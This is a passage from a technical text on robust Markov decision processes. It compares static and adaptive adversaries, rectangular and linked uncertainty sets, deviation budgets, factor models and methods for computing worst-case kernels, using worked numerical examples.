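The previous section described some non-rectangular sets that work with the Bellman equation as long as rewards do not depend on the next state. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that for these sets, too, static and adaptive adversaries are equivalent.

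### Changing the kernel on a timetable

An adversary can gain a lot from changing the kernel even if it sees nothing. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, Left and Right, and one action. The process earns 1 when it stays in the same state and 0 when it moves. One kernel always sends it to Left, and another always sends it to Right. The uncertainty set contains these two kernels and all their mixtures. The process starts in Left, and the discount factor is 0.9.

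A static adversary picks a single number $\lambda$, the probability of going to Left, and keeps it. The first step then pays 1 with probability $\lambda$. At every later step the process stays put if two successive draws agree, which has probability $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$. The discount factors for these later steps add up to 9, so

$$R(\lambda)=\lambda+9\big[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big].$$

The minimum is at $\lambda=17/36$, about 0.47, and leaves a return of about 4.99.

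An adversary that may change the kernel sends the process to Right, then to Left, and keeps alternating, so the process moves at every step and earns 0. The adversary could have fixed this sequence before the start, so its only advantage is being able to change the kernel.

In a plot of the probability of going to Left from Left against the probability of going to Left from Right, the original set is a diagonal of the unit square, because both probabilities equal $\lambda$. The rectangular extension is the whole square. At one of its corners, Left always leads to Right and Right always leads to Left, and this fixed kernel also yields 0. Even if a single cause governs both states, as the diagonal assumes, the guarantee of 4.99 holds only if that cause stays constant. If the cause can vary, the guarantee falls to 0.

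The adversary's information starts to matter if the process is equally likely to begin in either state. A static adversary then does best with $\lambda=½$, which leaves a return of 5. An adversary that chooses again at each step, but without seeing the current state, cannot tell which kernel would make the process move on the first step, so the average reward on that step is ½. After that, it knows the state because its previous choice determined it, and it keeps every later reward at 0. If it also sees the starting state, the return is 0.

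An adversary that chooses before it sees the state is in effect solving a partially observable MDP, a decision problem with a hidden state. It relies on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Grand-Clément shows that against a stationary policy, the adversary can choose optimally using only its current belief, and that the worst-case returns satisfy an equation much like the Bellman equation, with beliefs in place of states. In the example with Left and Right, the worst-case return is the smaller of the two probabilities in the belief.

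The best policy against such an adversary may have to keep track of time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the process starts at random in one of two states, and the discount factor is ½. In the first state, the policy chooses between two actions and earns 1 if its action matches the kernel that the adversary picked. The run then ends. In the second state, one kernel ends the run with no reward and the other moves the process to the first state.

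The adversary does not know the initial state, but it knows every later state because all the transitions are deterministic. The best policy plays the first action with probability ⅝ at the opening step and ½ at the next, which guarantees 5/16, or about 0.313. A stationary policy has to use the same probability at both steps, so it can guarantee at most 0.3, by playing that action with probability ⅗.

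### Policies that learn

The results about rectangular extensions apply to stationary policies. A policy that uses memory may have a guarantee that holds only while the kernel stays fixed.

The three-state example from the first section shows how much can be lost. In it, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and action 2 with probability $1-p$. The table gives the worst-case returns of two policies with a discount factor of 0.9. The first policy tosses a fair coin in every round, while the second tosses a coin once and then keeps to whichever action the first result favours.

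| What the adversary may do | Coin in every round | Learn, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| Fix $p$ at 0 or 1 | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| Fix $p$ anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Switch $p$ between 0 and 1 from round to round | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| Choose between 0 and 1 after seeing the action | 0 | 0 |

When $p$ is fixed at 0 or 1, the learning policy reaches the good state half the time in the first round, which is worth 0.45, and always reaches it after that, which is worth about 3.84. No policy can guarantee more than the total of about 4.29, because if the two values of $p$ were equally likely, any first action would reach the good state half the time, and no policy can do better in later rounds than always reaching it.

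One switch is enough to ruin this policy. Suppose $p$ is 1 in the first round and 0 in every later round. In the first round, the policy succeeds if it tries action 1 and fails if it tries action 2. Either way, it concludes that action 1 is better and plays it forever. But from the second round on, action 1 always leads to the bad state, so the policy gets only the 0.45 from the first round. As with the alternating kernels, the adversary could have planned the switch before the start.

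Even a policy that uses the full history cannot guarantee more than half of the maximum return, or 2.37. Suppose it plays action 1 with probability $x_t$, given the history so far. By setting $p$ to 0 or 1, the adversary can reduce the chance of reaching the good state to the smaller of $x_t$ and $1-x_t$, which is at most ½. The coin guarantees half of the maximum return because it keeps $x_t$ at ½, so the chance is the same whichever $p$ the adversary chooses.

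The set that contains only $p=0$ and $p=1$ is s-rectangular but not convex. As the previous section explained, memory helps against a static adversary only because $p=0.5$ is missing. An adversary that may switch can simulate $p=0.5$ by tossing a fair coin in each round to choose between 0 and 1. Grand-Clément proves more generally that when the adversary draws a new kernel independently at every step, without the policy seeing it, the expected return depends only on the average kernel. Such an adversary can therefore reproduce the effect of any average of the kernels in a nonconvex set, even if the set does not contain that average.

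A closed, convex s-rectangular set already contains every mixture of its models, so the best guarantee is the same against static and adaptive adversaries. But a policy that achieves this guarantee against a static adversary may not achieve it against an adaptive one. If $p$ is fixed anywhere from 0 to 1, the learning policy's worst case is $p=0.5$, where it earns 2.37, the same as the coin. Both policies are optimal for that problem. If $p$ can change, the coin still guarantees 2.37, but the learning policy guarantees only 0.45. A designer who expects the environment to change should therefore choose a stationary solution, which robust value iteration gives.

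### Deadlines

The agreement between static and adaptive adversaries also depends on the process being discounted and never ending, so that the future looks the same on every visit to a state. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the number of steps left also matters, and the two adversaries may differ even when the uncertainty set is convex and sa-rectangular.

Suppose that a process runs for two steps without discounting and starts in a state W. One row keeps it in W and pays 0.5. Another moves it to a state L and pays nothing at once, but L pays 1 at each later step. An adversary that can change rows keeps the process in W for the first step and moves it to L for the second, which leaves a total of 0.5. A static adversary has to use the same row, or the same mixture of the two, at both steps. If it keeps the process in W with probability $q$, the expected total is

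$$1-0.5q+0.5q^2,$$

which is never less than 0.875.

Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, describe a planner that looks a limited number of steps ahead. It builds a tree of possible histories by sampling and works backwards from the end. Each combination of history and action has its own independent set of permitted rows, so the adversary can choose differently at two points in the tree even if the state is the same at both. They state that this represents an adversary that adapts locally instead of committing in advance to a sequence of models, and that the resulting value is more conservative.

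In return, their planner can compute upper and lower bounds on the best robust value from the part of the tree it has sampled so far. They also derive bounds for a given policy that do not need rectangularity, so these apply when the uncertainty set links choices at different steps. Computing them requires optimising over the linked set, which may be hard.

### The link to stochastic games

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In these games, two players with opposite interests each choose an action at every step, and their actions together determine the reward and the probabilities for the next state. Grand-Clément shows that the two kinds of rectangular set correspond to two kinds of game.

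With an sa-rectangular set, the players take turns. The decision maker picks action $a$ in state $s$, the game moves to an intermediate position $(s,a)$, and the adversary picks the transition row from which the next state is drawn. Each step of the MDP becomes two moves, so the discount factor per move is $\sqrt{\gamma}$, or about 0.949 when $\gamma=0.9$. With a convex s-rectangular set, the players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's current choice. In both cases, rectangularity lets the adversary choose its action in each state independently of its actions in other states, as any player in a stochastic game can.

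One difference between the models is that a player in a game may randomise, whereas the adversary in a robust MDP picks a single transition kernel. Random choices affect the expected return only through the average kernel, so this difference disappears if the uncertainty set is convex. In a turn-based game, the adversary doesn't need to randomise.

The players in a game also see each other's past moves. In a robust MDP, the policy can depend on the states that result but not on the probabilities that produced them, and a static adversary cannot respond to anything. With discounted returns and the usual conditions on the uncertainty sets, both players in the game have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position, so the extra information doesn't help them and the game has the same value as the robust MDP.

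This lets us transfer results from the older theory, such as those on the long-run average reward per step, which game theorists have studied since the late 1950s. For an sa-rectangular set with finitely many kernels, a theorem about turn-based games implies that some deterministic stationary policy has the best worst-case average.

For s-rectangular sets, the transfer fails. The Mertens–Neyman theorem shows that a game with simultaneous moves and finitely many states and actions has a well-defined long-run average value, but strategies that come close to it may need the whole history, including the opponent's past moves. A static adversary cannot use such strategies, so the theorem does not directly determine what a policy can guarantee against it.

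### Static and dynamic uncertainty in verification tools

The distinction matters in practice in formal verification, where engineers use programs called model checkers to check whether a system meets its specification. Researchers in this field call the uncertainty static if the same row must apply on every visit to a state, and dynamic if the row may change between visits. Suilen and colleagues trace both terms to Iyengar.

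In an interval MDP, the most common model, the user does not have to choose between static and dynamic uncertainty. Each transition probability has its own lower and upper limit, which makes the uncertainty set sa-rectangular. Suilen and colleagues cite Iyengar's result that static and dynamic uncertainty give the same robust value for such sets if both the policy and the adversary are stationary. They also mention a similar result for the probability of reaching a target state in interval Markov chains, which are interval MDPs with one action per state.

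The choice does matter when the set links different states. A 2023 course on the website of PRISM, a widely used model checker, gives the example of a vehicle at sea that has to reach a goal. There are five possible kernels, one for still water and one for a current in each of four directions. One route costs 5 in still water and 14.05 under the worst of the five kernels. Another costs 11 in still water but never more than 13. These maxima assume a single kernel applies for the whole trip. If the current could change during the trip, neither maximum would be a valid bound.

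The rectangular version allows the most damaging current for every combination of position and move, which the course says gives the environment too much power. If the current is instead the same throughout, the vehicle can learn about it from its own drift. For example, if it finds that the current is pushing it north, it can safely pass to the west of a heavily penalised area. This version is harder to solve, because the best policies typically need memory and randomisation, and the problem is typically NP-hard. The course also describes a compromise in which the current stays fixed for a set number of steps at a time.

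Suilen and colleagues use the term "multi-environment MDP" for a finite list of possible kernels, one of which applies throughout. The three-state example with $p$ fixed at 0 or 1 is one with two environments. When the number of environments is arbitrary, deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in all of them is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input.

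A standard way to handle a controller with memory is to include the memory's contents in the state, which makes the controller stationary in the enlarged model. But the same physical situation then appears as several states, one for each possible content of the memory, and a rectangular algorithm allows different rows in each. For the learning policy above, this would give a guarantee of 0.45, which is correct under dynamic uncertainty but far too low under static uncertainty, where the policy guarantees 4.29.

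When the controller cannot see the state, static and dynamic uncertainty can no longer be assumed to give the same results, even for sa-rectangular sets. The controller usually has to remember past observations, so the results for stationary policies do not apply. Suilen and colleagues report that papers on this problem have often left their timing assumptions implicit, and that different assumptions lead to different optimal values. Two tools with different timing assumptions could therefore give different but correct guarantees for the same states, actions and intervals.

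## When errors in different states are linked

A single change in the environment often affects many states. A storm, for example, makes every river crossing on a route more dangerous. Such a correlated shift does not by itself break a rectangular guarantee, because a rectangular set contains every combination of permitted rows, including the one in which everything goes wrong at once. That combination often determines the guarantee. The rows of different states vary "independently" in the sense that the set allows every combination of them, not in the sense that bad rows are unlikely to occur together.

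### Two crossings

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross two rivers. It fails at the first with probability $f_1$ and at the second with probability $f_2$, and each of these lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The robot earns 1 if it crosses both rivers, without discounting, so its expected return is the probability of two safe crossings:

$$(1-f_1)(1-f_2).$$

The rectangular set contains every pair $(f_1,f_2)$ in a square. The worst pair is the corner where both are 0.3, which gives a guarantee of $0.7\times0.7=0.49$.

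Now suppose rain raises both risks together, so that $f_1=f_2$. The possible pairs form a diagonal of the square, so the set of pairs is not rectangular. The worst point on the diagonal is the same corner, so the true worst case is also 0.49 and the rectangular guarantee is exact.

Suppose instead that the wind determines the risks. Whichever way it blows, it exposes one river and shelters the other, so that $f_1+f_2=0.4$. The robot's chance of success is 0.64 if the risks are equal and 0.63 if they are 0.1 and 0.3. The true worst case is 0.63, and the rectangular guarantee of 0.49 is too cautious because it assumes that the wind blows both ways at once. The figure of 0.63 holds only if the wind stays the same for the whole trip. If it can turn between the crossings, the worst case is 0.49 again, as the earlier result on rectangular extensions implies.

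Any linked set lies inside its rectangular extension, so its worst case cannot be lower than the rectangular guarantee. A shift can break the guarantee only by moving some row out of its permitted range. If a flood raises both failure probabilities to 0.5, the robot succeeds only 25% of the time, below the guaranteed 49%. If just one river floods and the other's failure probability stays at 0.1, the robot succeeds 45% of the time. The guarantee fails even when the floods don't coincide, because the ranges were too narrow.

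This conclusion still holds when the common cause is random. If rain falls on half of all days and raises the risk at each river from 0.1 to 0.3, the robot's chance of success is 0.81 on dry days and 0.49 on rainy days, which averages to 0.65. The average cannot be below 0.49 because the chance is at least 0.49 on every day. If the risk at each river still averaged 0.2 but there were no common cause, the chance of success would be slightly lower, at 0.64.

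Correlation hurts the robot if the second river is a backup that it tries only after failing at the first. The chance that both attempts fail is 0.04 without a common cause and 0.05 with the rain. The rectangular worst case for this problem is $0.3\times0.3=0.09$, which is an upper bound in both cases.

### Ten crossings

With more rivers, a rectangular guarantee can become too low to be useful. If there are ten rivers and every risk is 0.1, the robot crosses them all with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. The rectangular worst case is $0.7^{10}$, about 0.028.

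A designer might consider ten bad crossings on one trip implausible, and so choose a set in which only one river's risk at a time can differ from 0.1. The guarantee rises to $0.9^9\times0.7$, or about 0.27. If a storm then raises all ten risks to 0.3, the true chance of success is 0.028, about a tenth of the guaranteed figure. Each risk is still within the range the designer allowed for that river, and the storm's kernel is outside the set only because more than one risk changed at once.

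The table shows how the guarantee for ten crossings depends on the designer's assumptions about how risks coincide. Every set except the first allows any single risk to reach 0.3.

| What the set allows | Guaranteed chance of ten safe crossings |
|---|---|
| Every risk is exactly 0.1 | 0.349 |
| One risk may rise to 0.3 | 0.271 |
| Two risks may rise to 0.3 | 0.211 |
| The squares of the rises add up to at most $0.2^2$ | 0.168 |
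| Every risk may rise to 0.3 | 0.028 |

The designer knows no more about any particular river in the fourth row than in the last, and the robot is no better at crossing. The higher numbers come entirely from assuming that large errors do not coincide. Less cautious sets often get their better guarantees this way, so it helps to ask what could cause a combination that the set excludes. A storm would be enough in the ten-river example, whereas in the wind example the wind would have to blow in two directions at once.

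### A limit on the number of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, proposed sets in which the rows of only a limited number of states can differ from their nominal values. They justify the limit with a theorem about independent deviations. Suppose that state $s$ deviates with probability $\alpha_s$, independently of the others, and write $m$ for the sum of these probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of deviating states is then no more than

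$$m+\frac{\ell}{3}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18m}{\ell}}\right),\qquad \ell=\log\frac1\delta.$$

If each of ten rivers deviates with probability 0.05 and the designer wants 99% confidence, the formula gives 4.67, so a limit of four deviations is enough. The robot's guaranteed chance of success is then about 0.13. In larger problems, the limit is a smaller fraction of the states. With 1,000 states that deviate at the same rate, the formula gives 73, so the designer can ignore every kernel in which more than 73 states deviate.

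This argument depends on the rivers deviating independently. Suppose a storm occurs on 5% of trips and raises the risk at all ten rivers. Each river still deviates with probability 0.05, but now they all deviate together. The limit of four fails on 5% of trips instead of fewer than 1%, and on those trips the chance of success is 0.028. No limit below ten would give 99% confidence. Mannor and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and motivate their model by saying that the parameters of different states are often only weakly correlated, or even independent.

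The model has two versions. In one, the adversary chooses the deviating states before the start. Solving this version is NP-hard in general, but tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. In the other, the adversary decides when to deviate as the process unfolds, and the limit applies to the number of steps at which it deviates. If the route forks, an adversary with one deviation left can wait to see which branch the robot takes and use the deviation there.

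Dynamic programming solves the second version if each state also records how many deviations the adversary has left. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the robust value at step $t$ in state $s$ with $d$ deviations left. For uncertain transitions and known rewards, define

$$q_t(s,d,a,p)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_{t+1}(s',d).$$

If $\hat p_{sa}$ is the nominal row and $d$ is at least 1, the value satisfies

$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\min\Big\{q_t(s,d,a,\hat p_{sa}),\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}q_t(s,d-1,a,p)\Big\}.$$

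The adversary either keeps the nominal row or uses one of its remaining deviations to choose a worse row. When $d=0$, it must keep the nominal row. For a limit of $D$ deviations, the algorithm works with $D+1$ copies of every state, so the extra computation is modest.

### Seeing how much of the budget is gone

In this equation the best action depends on $d$, so the decision maker has to know how many deviations have already occurred. Grand-Clément stresses that the budget model differs significantly from the usual model, in which policies do not see the transition probabilities.

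To see how much the information helps, suppose a robot makes two crossings. At the first, it fails with probability 0.1, or 0.3 if a deviation occurs there. At the second, it chooses between a bridge and a ford. It fails on the bridge with probability 0.1, or 0.5 if a deviation occurs there, and on the ford with probability 0.2 either way. At most one deviation can occur on the whole trip.

A robot that can see deviations takes the bridge if one has occurred at the first crossing, because the bridge cannot then deviate too. Otherwise it takes the ford. The robot succeeds with probability $0.7\times0.9=0.63$ if the adversary deviates at the first crossing, and $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ if the adversary waits. The guarantee is therefore 0.63, compared with 0.56 for a rectangular set that lets both crossings deviate.

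A robot that cannot detect deviations must treat every safe arrival at the second crossing alike. Its best policy is to take the bridge 47% of the time, which guarantees a chance of success of about 0.59. If it wrongly assumes the deviation has already happened and takes the bridge, the adversary can use the deviation there, and the chance of success falls to $0.9\times0.5=0.45$.

Mannor and colleagues describe two situations in which the decision maker could recognise a deviation. In the first, an outside signal reveals it, as when a helicopter crew sees a storm on the route or an investor sees a market crash. In the second, the deviation leads to outcomes that are almost impossible under the nominal model. Neither applies to a robot that learns only whether it got across. The robot crosses safely 90% of the time without a deviation and 70% of the time with one, so it can infer very little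 from one safe crossing about whether a deviation occurred.

Their storm example also shows why the unit of counting matters. The limit in the adaptive version applies to steps, so a storm that affects five legs of a flight uses up five deviations. If a designer sets the limit to 1 to allow for one storm, it will cover only one bad leg.

### Sets that leave only a few possibilities open

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016) generalised the budget model in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*. Seeing the rows for some states may narrow down the possible rows for the rest. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, the rows seen elsewhere can lead to at most $k$ different collections of possible rows.

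An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because knowing the rows of one state doesn't narrow down the rows of another. If one of ten rivers can deviate, $k=2$, because either the deviation has not happened yet or it has happened and all the remaining risks are 0.1. With a limit of $D$ deviations, $k$ is at most $D+1$. The algorithm labels each state with the collection that applies, so the enlarged model has at most $k$ times as many states.

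Each collection can contain infinitely many rows, but the number of collections has to be finite. No finite $k$ covers the wind example, because each value of $f_1$ leaves a different single value for $f_2$, and so a different collection. For instance, if the robot learns that $f_1=0.17$, then $f_2$ must be 0.23. The rain example fails for the same reason. These two examples show the simplest ways for one cause to link two states.

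Even a finite $k$ may be very large. Suppose there are ten possible weather conditions, each with its own s-rectangular set. Any row the decision maker sees may be compatible with several conditions, and each group of conditions that remain possible may allow a different collection of rows. There are $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ such groups, so the enlarged model might need that many copies of each state.

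Grand-Clément points out two further limitations. The decision maker must see the actual rows, including those for actions it did not take, because the label depends on them. The method also assumes a finite number of steps and at most one visit to each state, and it is unclear how to extend it to processes that never end.

### Joint norm balls

Another approach limits the total size of the errors instead of their number. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets of the form

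$$\mathcal{U}_p=\Big\{P:\ \|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta,\ \ \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)=1\ \text{for all }s,a\Big\},$$

where $\hat P$ is the nominal kernel. With $p=2$, the norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared errors. A large error in one row leaves less room for errors in every other row, as in the fourth row of the table for ten crossings.

Kumar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that every error is large at once, so they argue that rectangular sets, whose corners represent that case, are too cautious. They add that in high dimensions most of a cube's volume lies near its corners, outside the largest ball that fits inside it. That ball fills 79% of the square in two dimensions but only 0.25% of the cube in ten.

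Volume is a poor guide to probability when errors in different states are linked. If a storm raises ten risks by equal amounts, all the possible kernels lie on a line from the centre of the cube to one of its corners, and that line has zero volume. The argument from volume therefore needs errors that are at least roughly independent, as does the argument for a limited number of deviations.

With independent errors, a ball can be a good choice, though it needs a larger radius than one might expect. Suppose there are ten independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. A cube that contains them with 95% probability extends 2.80 from its center in each direction. The ball that fits inside this cube contains them with only 36% probability, and a ball needs a radius of 4.28 to reach 95%. This larger ball allows all ten errors to reach 1.35 together, while the cube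 allows them to reach 2.80, so the ball often gives a better guarantee with the same confidence. But if a common cause makes the ten errors equal, the ball's coverage drops to 82%, while the cube's rises to more than 99%.

### Shared factors

A designer who expects a common cause can build it into the model. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, assume that every row is a weighted average of a few underlying distributions, called factors:

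$$P_{sa}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i,\qquad w_i\in\mathcal{W}_i.$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states. The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, but the factors are uncertain. When a factor changes, every row that gives it some weight changes too.

In one of their examples, a doctor chooses drug doses for a patient whose risks in different health states may share causes such as genetics. For illustration, suppose a "recovery" factor leads to mild illness, while a "decline" factor leads to death with an unknown probability $q$, between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise to severe illness. Decline has a weight of 0.2 in a mildly ill patient's row and 0.5 in a severely ill patient's row. The risk of death at each step is then between 2% and 6% in the mild state and between 5% and 15% in the severe one. Both risks depend on $q$, so they rise and fall together.

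Goyal and Grand-Clément assume that the factors can vary independently, a condition called r-rectangularity. Without this condition, the factor form places no restriction on the uncertainty set, because a designer can write any set in this form by using a separate factor for each row. With it, they can compute an optimal policy by repeatedly finding the worst version of each factor for the current state values, then updating each state's value by choosing the best action against those factors. At least one optimal policy is deterministic.

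They describe the approach as "significantly less conservative" than earlier ones. Yet their assumption about the rewards means that linking the rows through independent factors makes no difference to the worst case. In their model, the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the next state. A factor can then do harm only by leading to states with low values, and one version of the factor is the most harmful for every row that uses it:

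$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')=\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}_i}\sum_{s'}w(s')\,v(s').$$

The weights affect how much harm the factor does, but not which version is worst. For the patient, death has a lower value than severe illness, so the worst case is $q=0.3$ in both health states. A rectangular set would let the adversary choose a different $q$ in each state, but it would still choose $0.3$ in both. The same is true of the two rivers in the rain.

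This is why such a factor set gives every stationary policy the same worst-case return as its rectangular extension. Grand-Clément proves that the best guarantee is also the same for both sets, even if policies can use the whole history, so a policy that tries to learn the factors as it goes cannot guarantee a higher return. The result still holds when the weights are also uncertain, as long as each row's weights can vary independently of everything else. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that sets of this kind "do not provide a genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance".

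The equality can fail if rewards depend on the next state, because different rows may then have different worst versions of the same factor. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process has two states, and the next state is the first one with the same unknown probability $p$, whatever the current state and action. One action pays 0 if the process stays where it is and −1 if it moves. The other pays −1 if it stays and 1 if it moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33. A policy guarantees −2.66 if it observes one transition, guesses from it which state is more likely, and from then on chooses the action that pays more if that state comes next. The link between the rows helps because what the policy learns in one state also applies in the other. But when rewards depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard in general, even with one factor.

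### What the factor experiments compared

If independent factors do not change the worst case, something else must explain the good results in Goyal and Grand-Clément's experiments. They compared a factor set with an s-rectangular set in two small problems. One is a machine with two actions and ten states, two of them for repairs. The other is the medical problem, which has five health states, death and three doses. In each, they scaled the returns so that the ordinary policy, meaning the best policy for the estimated kernel, earns 100 under that kernel.

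In the factor set, each entry of a factor could differ from its estimate by at most $\tau$. In the s-rectangular set, the same limit applied to each transition probability. The table gives their results for $\tau=0.09$, the largest value they tried. For the last measure, they drew 10,000 random kernels around the estimate, without linking the rows.

| Measure | Machine, factor set | Machine, s-rectangular set | Medical, factor set | Medical, s-rectangular set |
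|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case of the ordinary policy | 90.04 | 85.46 | 35.63 | 31.51 |
| Worst case of the robust policy | 90.04 | 86.62 | 36.56 | 38.69 |
| Robust policy under the estimated kernel | 100.00 | 97.81 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Robust policy, average over random kernels | 97.55 | 95.79 | 73.77 | 64.94 |

Most of these numbers favour the factor set, but they do not show a benefit from linking the rows, because Goyal and Grand-Clément compared the factor set with a separate s-rectangular set rather than its own rectangular extension. They note that the separate set does not contain the factor set. In both problems the rewards do not depend on the next state, so the later theorem applies, and the factor set's rectangular extension would have given the same worst cases as the factor set, 90.04 for the machine and 36.56 for the patient.

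The two sets also limit the total error in different ways. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the errors in each factor of the factor set can add up to at most $\sqrt S\,\tau$. Since each row is a weighted average of factors, the same limit applies to each row. In the s-rectangular set, all the rows of a state share a total of $\sqrt{SA}\,\tau$, and the adversary can put the whole amount on one action. For the machine, a single row can therefore have a total error of up to 0.40, compared with 0.28 in the factor set. For the patient, the limits are 0.38 and 0.22. The ordinary policy uses only one action in each state, so the s-rectangular adversary can do it more damage, as the first line of the table shows.

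A policy that mixes its actions can reduce this damage, because the adversary then has to divide its total among several rows. The factor set does not require this division, since the adversary can change all three of the patient's rows by up to 0.22 each. This may be why the s-rectangular set gives the better guarantee in the medical problem, 38.69 compared with 36.56. By this measure, the factor set was more cautious both here and at the two smaller values of $\tau$.

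The averages over random kernels do not show a benefit from linking either. In the machine problem, the robust policy for the factor set was identical to the ordinary policy, so it did better on random kernels only because the policy it was compared with was more cautious. The experiments do show that the size and shape of the set can matter a great deal, and that a poorly chosen s-rectangular set can lower average return by several points.

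### Parameters that do not fit the factor model

Many common causes do not act through independent factors with fixed weights. Wang and Si (2026) point out in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* that the causes behind a patient's risks usually depend on one another, and that the risks may depend on them nonlinearly. A joint confidence region also links the rows, because it limits a single measure of error across the whole kernel, so a large error in one row leaves less room for error in the others.

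With shared parameters of this kind, the rectangular guarantee is exact if one value of the parameters is the worst for every state, as with the rain. It may be too low if a change that makes one state worse makes another better, as with the wind. A designer can sometimes tell which case applies by examining the physical system before trying to solve the harder problem.

### Computing a worst case without rectangularity

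When the effects do conflict, finding the true worst case requires other methods. Most have an outer loop that improves the policy and an inner loop that finds the worst kernel for the current policy. The outer loop works for any kind of set, but the inner loop is hard. Kumar and colleagues cite a result that policy gradient gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, provided the inner loop supplies a nearly worst kernel at each step.

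A simple search for the worst kernel may stop too soon. Suppose $f_1$ in the wind example can now range from 0.1 to 0.35, with $f_2=0.4-f_1$. An algorithm that starts at $f_1=0.15$ and moves in whichever direction lowers the robot's chance of success will stop at $f_1=0.1$, where the chance is 0.63. The true worst case is at the other end, where the chance is about 0.62, but to get there the algorithm would have to pass through kernels that are better for the robot. In a rectangular set, the search can change each state's row separately. If no change to a single row makes the result worse from any starting state, the kernel is a true worst case.

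Mengmeng Li, Daniel Kuhn and Tobias Sutter developed two methods for this. One adds random noise to the search so that it can escape such dead ends. Wang and Si write that one of the two methods finds the global worst case but requires significant computation. The other is faster and uses no noise, and its error depends on how far the set is from being rectangular. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) identify the faster method as a Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the return with a linear approximation and moves towards the permitted kernel that minimises it. They report that dropping the rectangularity requirement adds a factor to the convergence rate.

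For joint norm balls, Kumar and colleagues use the special shape of the set. They show that a ball is a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, each with its own way of dividing the total error $\beta$ among the rows. Write $b$ for one such division. The worst kernel in each sa-rectangular set has a simple form, $\hat P-bk^{\top}$, in which $b$ gives the size of the error in each row and $k$ gives the direction in which all the rows shift. The search for a whole kernel therefore reduces to a search for two vectors:

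$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}_p}R(\pi,P)=J^\pi-\gamma\,\max_{b,\,k}\;\frac{(b^\pi\cdot d^\pi)\,(v^\pi\cdot k)}{1+\gamma\,(v^\pi_b\cdot k)}.$$

A dot between two vectors means the sum of the products of their matching entries. Here $J^\pi$ and $v^\pi$ are the policy's return and values under the nominal kernel, and $d^\pi$ is the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The vector $b^\pi$ averages the errors over the policy's actions, and $v_b^\pi$ is the value function with $b^\pi$ in place of the rewards. The adversary gains most by concentrating the error on rows that the policy uses often and shifting probability from high-value states to low-value ones.

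We can check the formula on the machine from the earlier sections. At its fast setting, the machine is worth 5.26 when the failure probability is 0.10. A total error of 0.1 in the row for the working state raises that probability to 0.15. With $b=0.1$ in this row and $k=(½,-½)$, the numerator is 1.385 and the denominator is 1.237. Multiplying their ratio by 0.9 gives a penalty of 1.01, which leaves 4.26, matching the robust value from value iteration.

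The formula applies only if $\beta$ is small enough that every kernel in the ball has valid probabilities. Kumar and colleagues also argue that the usual proof of NP-hardness does not cover these balls, because it needs sets with many separate constraints and a ball has only one. Their argument removes an obstacle to finding a fast algorithm but does not provide the algorithm. According to Wang and Si, Kumar and colleagues obtained a polynomial-time method for evaluating policies when $p=1$, where the ball limits the sum of the absolute errors. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, their approach did much better than brute-force search.

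Wang and Si avoid the search for a worst kernel by changing the objective. They consider the long-run average reward per step and assume that the adversary fixes one kernel at the start. Let $\alpha_P$ be the highest average reward that any policy could earn if it knew the kernel was $P$. No policy can guarantee more than the smallest $\alpha_P$ in the set. A learning algorithm that eventually does as well as the best policy for whichever kernel is true will earn at least this amount, so

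$$\sup_{\pi}\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}(\text{average reward})=\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\alpha_P.$$

The links between the states do not matter, because the algorithm learns the kernel instead of planning for every possibility. The main condition is that the process is weakly communicating, which roughly means that the decision maker can always get from one state to another, except for states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. Without this condition, a mistake made while learning could be irreversible. Wang and Si give an example where the condition fails and every policy falls behind by an amount that grows in proportion to time.

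A long-run average doesn't depend on what happens in any finite period, so a policy could waste its first million steps without changing the average. For standard learning algorithms, the total shortfall typically grows with the square root of the number of steps. If it were exactly the square root, the shortfall would be 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million. The average shortfall per step would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total would keep growing because the algorithm never stops exploring.

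Wang and Si therefore designed a policy whose expected total reward over any period stays within a constant of what the robust average would give. The policy starts each stage by following the best stationary policy for a candidate worst-case kernel, while a statistical test checks whether the observed transitions fit that kernel. If they don't, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. Over time, the stages get longer and false alarms become rarer. The policy rarely has to explore when the candidate kernel is the true one, and the test usually detects a wrong candidate quickly. The constant depends on how much the starting state matters under the worst-case kernel, so it can still be large in a system that recovers slowly from a bad start.

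## Disturbances that persist over time

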